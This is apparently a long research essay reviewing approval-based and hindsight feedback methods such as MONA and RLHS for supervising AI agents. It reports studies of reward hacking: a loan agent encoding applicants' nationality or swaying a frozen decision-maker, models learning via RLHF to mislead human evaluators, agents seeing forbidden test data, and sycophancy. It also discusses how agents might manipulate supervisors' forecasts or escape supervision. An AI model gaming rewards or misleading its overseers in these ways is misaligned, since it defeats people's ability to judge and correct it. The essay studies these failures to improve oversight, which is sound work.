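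A stronger predictor widens the range of plans the supervisor can evaluate, but its predictions may not serve the supervisor's aims. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality. They would correctly bet that the agent would earn a high reward, and the supervisor would take the high price to mean that the summary was good. A market that predicts the reward more accurately would therefore lead the supervisor to rate the hack more highly.

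RLHS is closest to having the supervisor finish the task in a simulator, except that a simulated customer finishes it instead. The chatbot gives advice, the customer acts on it, and the simulated result determines the feedback. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, RLHS's weak point is the chatbot's influence over what the customer does.

### When a frozen model finished the task

They tested this weakness in the version of the loan task where a frozen model, one that training never changed, made a decision from the agent's summary. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

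Freezing the decision-maker did not prevent the hack. The agent could no longer develop a private code with its future self, but it soon learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summaries. Changing only the applicants' nationalities again confirmed that nationality was influencing the decisions. An agent trained with MONA had not learned this hack when approval came from a model that only rated the summaries.

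Farquhar and colleagues cite this result against hindsight feedback, including RLHS. The warning is fair, and the result also exposes a gap in Liang and colleagues' safeguard, which requires that the outcome of a given choice not depend on what the agent said. The loan experiment meets that requirement, because once the frozen model has accepted or rejected an application, the reward depends only on the decision and the label in the data. The agent cheated by influencing the decision. RLHS has to allow such influence, since advice is useless if it can't affect what people do.

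The shopping task was safe from this hack because its measure of success was accurate. A chatbot that steers the customer towards a suitable, cheap television is doing its job. In the loan task, the labels rewarded discrimination, so an agent could earn a high reward by steering the decision-maker towards discriminating. Independent simulation prevents an agent from misrepresenting a result, but it can't correct a reward given for the wrong results.

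The loan experiment also makes it harder to assign each danger to one method. Farquhar and colleagues call the hack multi-step because it needs both a slanted summary and a decision based on it. But they call the early hack in ordinary training single-step because it worked on an untrained reader, and they say it resembles the hack that exploited the frozen model. By that standard, the frozen-model hack is also closer to single-step, even though its reward came from later results.

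### Can a learned supervisor replace a perfect one?

The ranking of the six constructions rests mostly on argument, and Farquhar and colleagues leave testing it across realistic tasks to others. Heath, an independent researcher, began testing it with the camera game in a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The preprint compares a perfect supervisor with noisy, deliberately mistaken and learned ones.

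The learned supervisors were simple statistical classifiers trained on actions sampled from recorded trajectories, and they scored new actions without access to their results. So a supervisor can learn from past results and still judge each new action in advance. But someone has to know which past trajectories were hacks. A classifier trained only on recorded rewards would give high scores to blocking the camera, just as a prediction market might to the slanted loan summaries.

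Heath varied the optimisation horizon between one and four steps, the number of training examples between 512 and 2,048, and the number of training steps between 768 and 3,072. Frequent hacking did not return under any learned supervisor, but the agents mostly failed at the task. Even the best reported run showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time and had an average true return of −0.363. An agent that used all 50 moves without pushing in a box would score −0.5, so the agent in that run had learned very little.

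Heath also reproduced the original calculation of the best policies for the game. But most settings with learned supervisors had only one run, and the preprint doesn't test approval based on letting the supervisor or the agent finish the task in a simulator, which it leaves for future work. It therefore can't show at what point hacking returns along the range of ways to construct approval.

### Judging imagined behaviour before the agent acts

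A simulator can also let people correct an agent before it does any harm, for example by labeling driving off the track as bad before the agent has done it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The method generates imaginary trajectories with a learned model of the environment, has a person label them with rewards, and trains a reward model on the labels.

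ReQueST searches for the trajectories from which the reward model will learn the most. Some are ones the model currently scores highly, so if it gives a high score to useless or dangerous behaviour, the person is likely to see that behaviour and correct the score. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. They found that its reward models worked better in new situations than those from earlier methods, and that it corrected reward hacking before the agent was deployed.

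In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) later used ReQueST with human contractors in a three-dimensional world where an agent had to collect objects. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. This suggests that people can usefully judge imagined behaviour, and it is better evidence for that than tests with simulated users can provide.

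In ReQueST, the supervisor judges events in hindsight, but the events are simulated, and the agent that will eventually act can't stage them to impress the supervisor. That agent still has an incentive for multi-step hacking, because it can plan many steps ahead to maximise the finished reward model's output, including by exploiting any mistakes that the search missed.

### Do better simulators help?

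Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as world models become more accurate, because the feedback will be better grounded. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In their view, an imperfect simulator can even make training safer by leaving out the feature of the world that a hack depends on.

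The earlier machine-and-meter example shows how both can be right. A simulator that predicts the machine's real output will show that tampering produces nothing, but one that predicts the meter's reading will show 100. The more accurately the second simulator models the meter, the more reliably it rewards tampering. Better simulation therefore helps only if the supervisor sees the result that matters, rather than a measurement the agent can falsify.

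Whether hindsight helps depends on the same distinction. It helps most against single-step deception that later events will expose and the agent has no further chance to hide, such as a false claim about a television or flattery that leads someone into a bad decision. Hindsight is dangerous when the agent keeps acting between the deception and the judgement, because it can then change what the supervisor sees. If approval ignores the results, the agent has no reason to manipulate them, but it can still mislead the supervisor by making a single action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues propose using scalable oversight to address that problem, and argue that the combination will be safer for systems far more capable than people. Neither group has tested the combination against simulated hindsight.

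### Showing only the next state

As a compromise for agents that use computers, Rohin Shah has suggested letting the supervisor see the immediate consequence of an action but nothing later. Suppose an agent booking a restaurant table clicks "Menu" instead of "Book". An inattentive supervisor might approve the click but would notice the mistake when the menu appeared. Shah thought showing this much was probably safe and would prevent many simple errors.

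MONA's theorem supports him. Its diagram already has an arrow from the state an action produces to the approval for that action, so letting the supervisor see that state gives the agent no incentive to control later states. The camera game comes close to testing this idea. The approval for each move was the value of the position it led to, and the agent learned the intended behaviour. But that supervisor knew the whole position and the correct goal, so the agent could not deceive it by blocking the camera.

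A supervisor with less information loses some protection against tampering by looking at the result before judging. If an action tampers with the machine's meter, the false reading appears at the next step, and a supervisor who believes it gives the action a high score. Myopic training then rewards the tampering because it took only one action.

The size of a step also matters. Shah recommended that if each action is as small as a click, a step should contain perhaps a hundred of them. The agent would then take a hundred clicks before the next state, which gives it far more opportunity to prepare what the supervisor sees. Very short steps reduce that opportunity, but the next state then reveals less about whether the plan is good.

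Seeing the next state often doesn't help a supervisor judge advice. If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K, the customer is pleased right away, but the resolution becomes apparent only when someone switches the television on. The supervisor needs the product list or an independent prediction of what the customer will receive. The next state is more useful for checking whether an action had its intended immediate effect, such as opening the right page or saving a file, provided the agent can't easily fake the evidence. The supervisor still has to predict whether that effect will help complete the task.

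## How accurately can people and models judge an action in advance?

Approval feedback can only be as good as the prediction it is based on. To measure how accurate those predictions are, researchers need a task in which people score many actions in advance and someone then carries them all out, including the unpromising ones. Research ideas work well for this because reviewers are used to scoring proposals, and experiments can later show whether each idea worked. Most of the evidence comes from AI research, where experiments are fairly quick and standard tests score the results.

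### The same ideas before and after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that other experts had already scored. Human researchers had written 19 and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as coding, factual accuracy and social bias. Participants named the topics they preferred and then received an idea at random, without learning who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the finished projects.

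The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| **Excitement** | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| **Overall** | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers scored the AI ideas higher on all four measures. Afterwards the AI ideas averaged lower, though with only 43 ideas this difference is not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores also fell further on every measure, and those differences are statistically significant. Reviewers were therefore too optimistic about the model's proposals in particular, and a supervisor of an AI agent would be judging proposals of that kind.

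Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Participants made about three changes to each idea, all to experimental details such as the dataset, and reviewers found the human and AI projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. For six AI ideas, participants used cheaper automatic ratings instead of the planned human raters, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which the earlier reviewers had mostly missed. Some of these faults may have been visible in the proposals,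 so a supervisor with a good checklist might have caught them without waiting for results.

### Predicting a score and picking a winner

Reviewers accurately predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas but could barely tell which of those ideas would work. The average effectiveness score for human ideas was 4.83 before the experiment and 4.78 afterwards. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas.

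If the two sets of scores follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the probability that the higher-scoring of two ideas also turns out better is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.02 corresponds to about 51% accuracy and 0.17 to about 56%, where guessing gives 50%. These estimates are rough because, with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, which would lower the correlation even if the earlier predictions were good.

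Errors in a supervisor's average score and errors in ranking affect training differently. DeepSeek's algorithm subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each attempt's score, so overrating every attempt by 1.9 points does not change what the agent learns. Ranking the attempts wrongly trains the agent to favor worse ones. An error in the average matters when the agent could also do nothing, because a supervisor who overrates every available action may encourage the agent to act when it should stop. It also matters in MONA, which adds approval to the reward for the current step, so approval and reward must be on the same scale.

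People score actions inconsistently, which is another reason to trust comparisons more than absolute scores. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with a virtual dog, people scored the same step very differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Metz and colleagues note that feedback can also depend on what a person knows and how tired they are. A score of 7 may not mean the same thing a week later, but comparing two actions in one sitting avoids much of this drift.

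People often score an action by the consequences they expect, and two well-known training methods rely on this. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, the agent learns to predict a person's score for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up later scores, because Knox and Stone assumed that the person had already allowed for the consequences. COACH, proposed by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats each score as a measure of how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Knox and colleagues later interpreted people's preferences between stretches of behaviour in a similar way. But even if people often judge actions by their expected consequences without being asked to, their judgements may not be accurate when the task is hard.

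### Which of two ideas will work better?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested predictions of which of two research ideas would work better. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and wrote descriptions that left out the results. The better idea was the one that had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, with a minimum of three. Every test pair included an idea published after June 2024, when the training data for their model, GPT-4.1, ended.

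Wen and colleagues built a system that searched for earlier papers on related methods, summarised them and chose between two ideas. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas with known winners. They compared the system with 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, who spent about nine minutes on each judgement.

| Pairs | Who chose | Correct |
|---|---|---|
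| 45 difficult pairs in language processing | Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| The same 45 | The best expert on each topic, identified afterwards | 60.0% |
| The same 45 | Fine-tuned system | 64.4% |
| 1,585 published pairs from several fields | Fine-tuned system | 77.0% |
| 33 unpublished pairs | Fine-tuned system | 63.6% |

The experts' 48.9% is consistent with the weak correlations in the study of executed ideas. The system's lead over them is less certain, because luck could explain differences of this size. It chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs, against 22 for the majority of experts and 27 for the best experts. But the scoring was stricter for the system, which had to pick the correct idea whichever one came first in the prompt. Random answers would be right in both orders for only 25% of pairs.

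The gain from fine-tuning is much clearer because the test was much larger. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. Searching for related papers also helped when GPT-4.1 was given summaries of the whole papers rather than just the abstracts. On 600 pairs, it scored 42.0% without searching, 38.8% with the abstracts, which biased it towards older ideas, and 53.0% with the summaries. Training the model to write out its reasoning before choosing did not help, probably because its reasoning about these questions was already poor.

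Papers usually report new methods that beat older ones, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, but the system did rely somewhat on surface features. They tested 289 of the features that a language model suggested might influence it, such as how specialised an idea was. On average, the system was right in 81.3% of pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature, and in 68.5% where it did not.

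The unpublished pairs are the closest to a real forecast. Experts had spent about 103 hours on each new idea, which Wen and colleagues paired with the standard method it was meant to improve. The system got 21 of the 33 pairs right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 80%. They don't report how well a simple rule, such as always picking the standard method, would have done.

### Smaller predictors and larger differences

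In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models with only 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Under the same strict rule about order, their best model chose correctly in 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training.

The trained model was right 70.9% of the time when the two ideas' results differed by about one standard deviation of the scores on that leaderboard, and about 85% of the time when they differed by two or three. This pattern is encouraging for supervision, because picking the worse of two nearly equal actions makes little difference to the result. GPT-5 did not show the same pattern, with an accuracy of 61.9% for the smallest differences and 56.0% for the largest.

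In the main test, the ideas used for training and for testing came from the same years, so it did not show whether the models could predict the results of later research. Mule and colleagues therefore also tested their models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, taken from papers published in 2024 or later. The model that had scored 77.1% on the main test scored 45.7% on these pairs, almost the same as GPT-5, and the best of their other models scored 49.1%. On pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied, their best model scored 67.5%, well below what Wen and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning GPT-4.1. Small predictors seem to learn much more about the kind of research they were trained on than about research in general.

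Mule and colleagues also wanted explanations, so they rewarded some models for reaching the right answer after writing out their reasons. One model stopped giving reasons during training. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before choosing. Another sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Both models still chose correctly in more than 70% of test pairs. A supervisor could use such a predictor to rank actions, but could not rely on its explanations to check the ranking.

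### Training planners on judgements or on results

Developers can also use these judgements to train the model that writes the plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, without carrying out any of the plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, received the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B then checked the plan against the rubric and seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. A plan that met seven of the ten requirements without breaking a guideline scored 0.7.

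This is approval feedback with some hindsight. The grader has no outcome to check for the new plan, but its rubric comes from researchers who finished a similar project. The rubric makes grading easier, but it may penalise a plan that would reach the goal by a route those researchers never considered.

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans a model wrote before and after training, with three experts for each of 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgements and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original model's. They expected the trained model's plan to lead to better research outcomes in 73.4% of judgements, but found it more feasible in only 36.4%. The forecast of better outcomes should carry little weight by itself, since reviewers in the study of executed ideas made similar forecasts and did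 little better than chance at picking the ideas that worked.

The grader also became less reliable as training went on. After about 120 steps its scores kept rising, but those from Claude Sonnet 4 did not rise as much. Claude Sonnet 4 is a stronger model that had helped to select the training examples but did not supply the rewards. The plans had begun to include superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version of the trained model from step 100.

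In this kind of training, a model can also earn a high score by paraphrasing the goal if the goal and the rubric come from the same part of a paper. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by taking the goal from each paper's aims and background, and the rubric from its methods and experiments. Its goals revealed 3.7% of the rubric criteria, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets. With the same training recipe, models trained on *PaperGym* data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, and models trained on an existing dataset, RubricHub Science, won 28.2%.

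In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-30B on the results of its ideas. It proposed changes to a program that trains a language model, another model wrote the code, and a computing cluster ran it. In one task, the reward was the resulting model's accuracy in mathematics. In the other, it depended on how well a small model predicted text after 25 minutes of training. Ideas whose code failed to run received a reward of 0.

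Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics result from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The model increasingly proposed simple changes. In the text-prediction task, 51 of the first 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so simple ideas earned rewards more reliably. Rewarding results doesn't guarantee a discovery like AlphaGo's Move 37 if the agent stops trying unusual ideas.

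Si and colleagues got better results from the same kind of feedback by searching for ideas without retraining the model. They put earlier ideas and their results into the prompt, then asked for new ideas and for variants of the successful ones. Within ten rounds, the best idea scored 69.4% on the mathematics task, compared with 48.0% for the starting program and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, the best idea cut the time needed to train the small model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models than the reinforcement learning did, so the comparison doesn't show that search is the better way to use results.

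The gains from rubrics and from execution are hard to compare, because the first were measured by experts' opinions and the second by performance. The two methods also had opposite side effects. Rubric scores led the model to write more elaborate plans, since a grader that only read the plans barely took the drawbacks of complexity into account. Execution led the model to prefer simple ideas, since complicated ones often failed. Execution also required up to 1,024 processors running at once and safeguards against cheating. During early development, models several times changed the program in ways that let it see the words it was supposed to predict.

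### Learning foresight from hindsight

Results can also train the prediction itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, have an agent write down what might go wrong before it starts a task. The agent then makes its attempt. If it fails, a frozen copy of the same model reads the record of the attempt, the correct answer and any notes on the error. The copy then goes through the agent's forecast word by word and works out how likely each possible next word is, given what it now knows. Training moves the agent's own probabilities towards the copy's by reducing

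the sum over the forecast of D(P(next word | task, finished attempt), P(next word | task))

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and both distributions also depend on the part of the forecast already written. Suppose a sales agent loses an order because its email didn't mention a delivery date. The copy has this information, so it gives "delivery" a higher probability than the agent does at the point where the forecast lists possible problems. The agent then becomes slightly more likely to predict the problem next time, when it won't have the customer's reply.

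Zhang and colleagues added this exercise, with a small weight, to ordinary training on results. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 46.2% to 56.3%, and its success rate in a simulated household rose from 67.8% to 71.0%. The exercise helped most where ordinary training gave the model almost nothing to learn from. On programming problems, a 2-billion-parameter model failed every attempt in 98% of its groups of attempts, so comparing attempts within a group provided almost no signal. Its final success rate was 0.0% with ordinary training alone and 60.6% with the exercise added.

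Part of this gain could come from the correct answers, which ordinary training uses only to mark attempts right or wrong. But when Zhang and colleagues added the exercise to a method that already showed the solutions to a copy of the model, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score also rose, from 41.8% to 48.1%.

These scores measure how well the agent did its tasks, not how often its forecasts were right. In two training runs, the gap between the agent's probabilities and those of its better-informed copy shrank by 47% and 30%, which shows only that the agent learned to write more like the copy. When the researchers had four trained models state their forecasts before acting in the simulated household, one model's success rate rose by 5 points and the others barely changed. One forecast wrongly treated a limit on what the agent could carry as a limit on what the destination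 could hold.

Approval feedback needs a supervisor that can make predictions, but the predictor here is the agent itself. A developer could use the same method to train a separate supervisor. Like the learned supervisors in Heath's camera game, it would judge each new action without seeing its result.

### How far the findings carry over

The findings about ranking apply best to supervising AI agents, because a supervisor often has to choose between several actions an agent could take in the same situation. They suggest training the supervisor on many past cases with known outcomes, since this improved prediction far more than general ability or a few minutes of an expert's attention did. They also suggest testing the supervisor on new kinds of work, because the small models lost most of their advantage there.

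The value of an action depends on who continues the work after it, so an agent's supervisor has to judge the agent's skill as well as the action. Reviewers of research ideas mostly avoid this problem. Si and colleagues had two models write the code for the same mathematics ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Claude wrote the code, 84% of the ideas produced a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. A supervisor who understood an idea perfectly could still misjudge its value by misjudging the agent's skill.

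Research ideas are probably harder to judge than most of an agent's actions. The ideas in these studies were meant to be new, so nobody had direct experience of them, whereas a supervisor who approves a click or a database query has usually seen many like it. The experts' near-chance results are therefore a poor guide to how well supervisors can judge routine steps, but they do suggest that supervisors may struggle with the inventive plans for which Ngo thought approval would work worst.

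There is the least evidence about long horizons. According to Mule and colleagues, language models have come close to the accuracy of competitive human forecasters on world events, but those forecasts aren't about which action an agent should take. In the studies of research ideas, the results arrived within months at most, and none of the researchers compared short-range forecasts with long-range ones. Waiting for results doesn't fully solve this problem. Si and colleagues warn that an idea that succeeds in a short experiment on a small model may fail on a larger one, so a supervisor who rewards the experiment's result is still making a prediction.

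## Can an agent mislead the supervisor's predictions?

MONA gives an agent no reason to use today's email to set up a reward next week, but the agent still gains if today's email looks better than it is. Less obviously, when a supervisor judges an action by imagining the future, that future may include the agent's manipulation, and the supervisor may approve the first step towards it.

### Answers that look right

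Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to convince people that wrong answers are correct. One small model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Both first learned to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scoring well on a stand-in for a human judge. For the stories, the stand-in was a reward model. For the programs, it was a check on the two easiest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

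People then judged work from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
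|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories, reward model built for the task** | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Stories, general reward model** | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs, two easiest tests** | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed other tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those it wrote before training, but made more mistakes. Each answer was a single step, so a shorter optimisation horizon would not have helped.

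Many researchers took this as proof that standard training produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the model being trained received only the beginning of each story. In 86–88% of cases that wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

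Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. The older model or its prompt must therefore have contributed to the hacking, although Chandna and colleagues attribute all of it to the missing text. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with people. The original researchers replied that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source, although their paper had not mentioned the restriction.

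The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF does by default. It is better evidence about a supervisor who can read the agent's argument but has nothing to check it against. Many people who approve an expert's plan are in that position.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Questioning a model doesn't reliably help either, since a supervisor who challenges a proposal may get a more agreeable one that is no better. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers.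 The paper suggests that RLHF may be the cause but did not test this.

### How persuasive are current models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

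The models' advantage seems to come from saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model held to human length and speed made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy mattered much less. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

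Hackenburg and colleagues had told the models to persuade, so the study doesn't show that training on approval makes a model try to persuade. Their listeners also had no reason to check anything, unlike a supervisor with tools and time. But the results suggest that a supervisor who lets an agent explain its actions should limit the length of the explanation and verify the claims separately. They also suggest that the timing of the judgment matters, because the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. Approval feedback usually arrives while the effect is strongest, and the agent learns from that score even if the supervisor later reconsiders.

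### Persuasion in an imagined future

Ngo's objection to myopic training goes further, because the agent in his example influences the supervisor before it has written anything persuasive. The agent is writing a novel that is supposed to become a bestseller, and the supervisor scores one paragraph at a time so that the agent has no reason to plan a longer manipulation. The agent still plans a book that contains pro-AI propaganda. The first paragraph is harmless, but to judge how much it will help the book, the supervisor has to imagine the rest, including the propaganda. The imagined propaganda makes the supervisor like the book a little more and give the first paragraph a higher score. Training then reinforces whatever thinking produced the plan.

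Ngo doubted that a supervisor could foresee propaganda without imagining it in enough detail to fall for it. He argued that the supervisor must also decide whether the propaganda will help the book sell, and can't do that without examining it. He thought that predictions too vague to reproduce the propaganda would also be too vague for useful work. For example, an agent that builds a rocket may need to make a particular bolt months before anyone fits it, and a supervisor who can't foresee the need for that bolt can't reward the agent for making it.

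A supervisor can sometimes avoid this dilemma. An engineer can approve a bolt because it matches a drawing, without imagining the launch, and a publisher can ask one person to read the propaganda and another to score the paragraph. The dilemma is hardest to avoid when the work's quality depends on its effect on people, as with a novel or a speech, because it is hard to predict whether readers will be moved without being moved oneself.

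### Seeing the score but not the route

Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner in their interview about MONA and arrived at a more general version. Suppose an agent proposes to set up a company that will report a profit of 10 by fraud, while an honest plan would earn 6. What the supervisor approves depends on how much of this the supervisor foresees:

| What the supervisor foresees | Score for setting up the company | Score for the honest plan | What the agent learns |
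|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither the profit nor the fraud** | 0 | 6 | The honest plan |
| **The profit but not the fraud** | 10 | 6 | To set up the company |
| **Both** | Below 0 | 6 | The honest plan |

Better foresight can make a supervisor less safe before it makes them safer. A supervisor who foresees nothing sees no point in the company. One who can forecast the profit but not where it comes from approves the company, and one who foresees everything rejects it.

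Lindner first replied that Ngo had described a policy that would score well but hadn't shown that training would find it. Ngo's novelist already has a long manipulative plan when the story begins. Training moves a model by small changes that raise its score, and Lindner thought this process was much less likely to produce such a plan. Filan answered with a story he admitted was unrealistic. An agent that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly toxic to the brain and pleasant to take. The supervisor imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving a thumbs-up, and so gives a thumbs-up now. The next chemical is a little stronger. Every small change raises the score, so the agent doesn't need a plan. Lindner didn't object to the story but said the question was how often such things happen.

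His second reply was that people rarely half-understand a hack. He expected them either to miss it completely or to recognise it, and he struggled to think of a case where someone predicts the result well but doesn't see that the method is bad. He granted that a prediction market could be one. Filan offered another, in which the agent hands the job to a second program, a company or a person. The supervisor can check that this helper has the right goal and is good at achieving goals, but can't foresee how it will achieve this one. A rule against approving such helpers wouldn't be much use, because it would cover almost anything that pursues a goal. Lindner agreed that approving the helper amounts to approving whatever achieves the goal, and said he had no general way to avoid this when designing approval.

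His first reply is a fair answer to the novel example, but it doesn't help with the company example, where the supervisor's forecast directly creates the incentive and the agent needs to propose the company only once. The agent in the frozen-model loan task learned to slant its summaries in much the same way, though its approval came from an actual result rather than a forecast.

His second reply seems too optimistic. Investors and managers routinely forecast that a person or firm will deliver without knowing how. Half-knowledge may also become more common as supervisors improve, because the most accurate predictors of research results learned from past outcomes, and some of them chose well but gave useless reasons. Such a predictor is in the middle row of the table by design. It does harm only if a bad route to a high score exists and the agent finds it, and the MONA experiments don't measure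 how often that would happen.

Lindner made the more practical point that a supervisor can become suspicious of a predicted outcome before it happens. Someone who watches a simulation of themselves taking a drug and then praising it is more likely to object than someone who has already taken it. That protection depends on seeing how the outcome comes about, so a supervisor who receives only a predicted score doesn't have it.

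### Does short-term training produce short-term thinking?

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training can still produce a model that thinks more than one step ahead, because planning helps the model find actions that a far-sighted supervisor will score highly.

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes illustrates how strange a truly short-sighted agent would be. Before sending each email, it would be certain that the world was about to end and that its boss would then judge that one email at the gates of heaven. It would be just as certain before the next email, although the world had not ended. Even lazy or selfish employees don't think like this, because they know they will have to deal with the reply.

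Byrnes expects a capable agent to end up caring about the future as well as its next score. Suppose a sales agent has come to want orders for their own sake. It writes emails that are likely to win orders, and the supervisor approves of them because they are. Training would correct the agent if it gave up approval today for an order next month, but as long as the same emails earn both, each approval strengthens the wish for orders. The agent may not have to choose between approval and orders until it meets a situation unlike anything in training, such as a chance to escape supervision altogether, and a low score would then come too late to correct it.

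No experiment has yet settled this argument about what might happen inside a model. Holden Karnofsky, whose version of process-based supervision Byrnes was assessing, accepted that the problem could arise but thought it noticeably less likely than problems from rewarding unintended results. Byrnes also warns that his argument concerns future agents that learn somewhat like a human brain, and that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

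### Imitation instead of approval

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, cares more about how a model thinks than how it is trained. He hopes that a model concerned only with its own next output would have no reason to behave well during training in order to pursue other aims later. In reply to Ngo, he argued that a supervisor could avoid being manipulated by never judging the agent's actions at all. The supervisor works out what to do independently, and training rewards the agent for matching that answer:

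score = −(distance between the agent's answer and the supervisor's)

If the novelist's paragraph contains clever persuasion that the supervisor wouldn't have written, that persuasion only increases the distance. The supervisor never has to read the paragraph or imagine where it leads, so the paragraph can't affect the score in any other way.

Ngo accepted this as a reasonable exception, though he doubted that imitation could compete with other kinds of training. Wen and colleagues' results weakly support Hubinger, since the models they tested started as imitators, and people caught more of the models' mistakes then than after training on approval. But the comparison has the same faults as the rest of that experiment, and imitators still make mistakes, even if people catch more of them.

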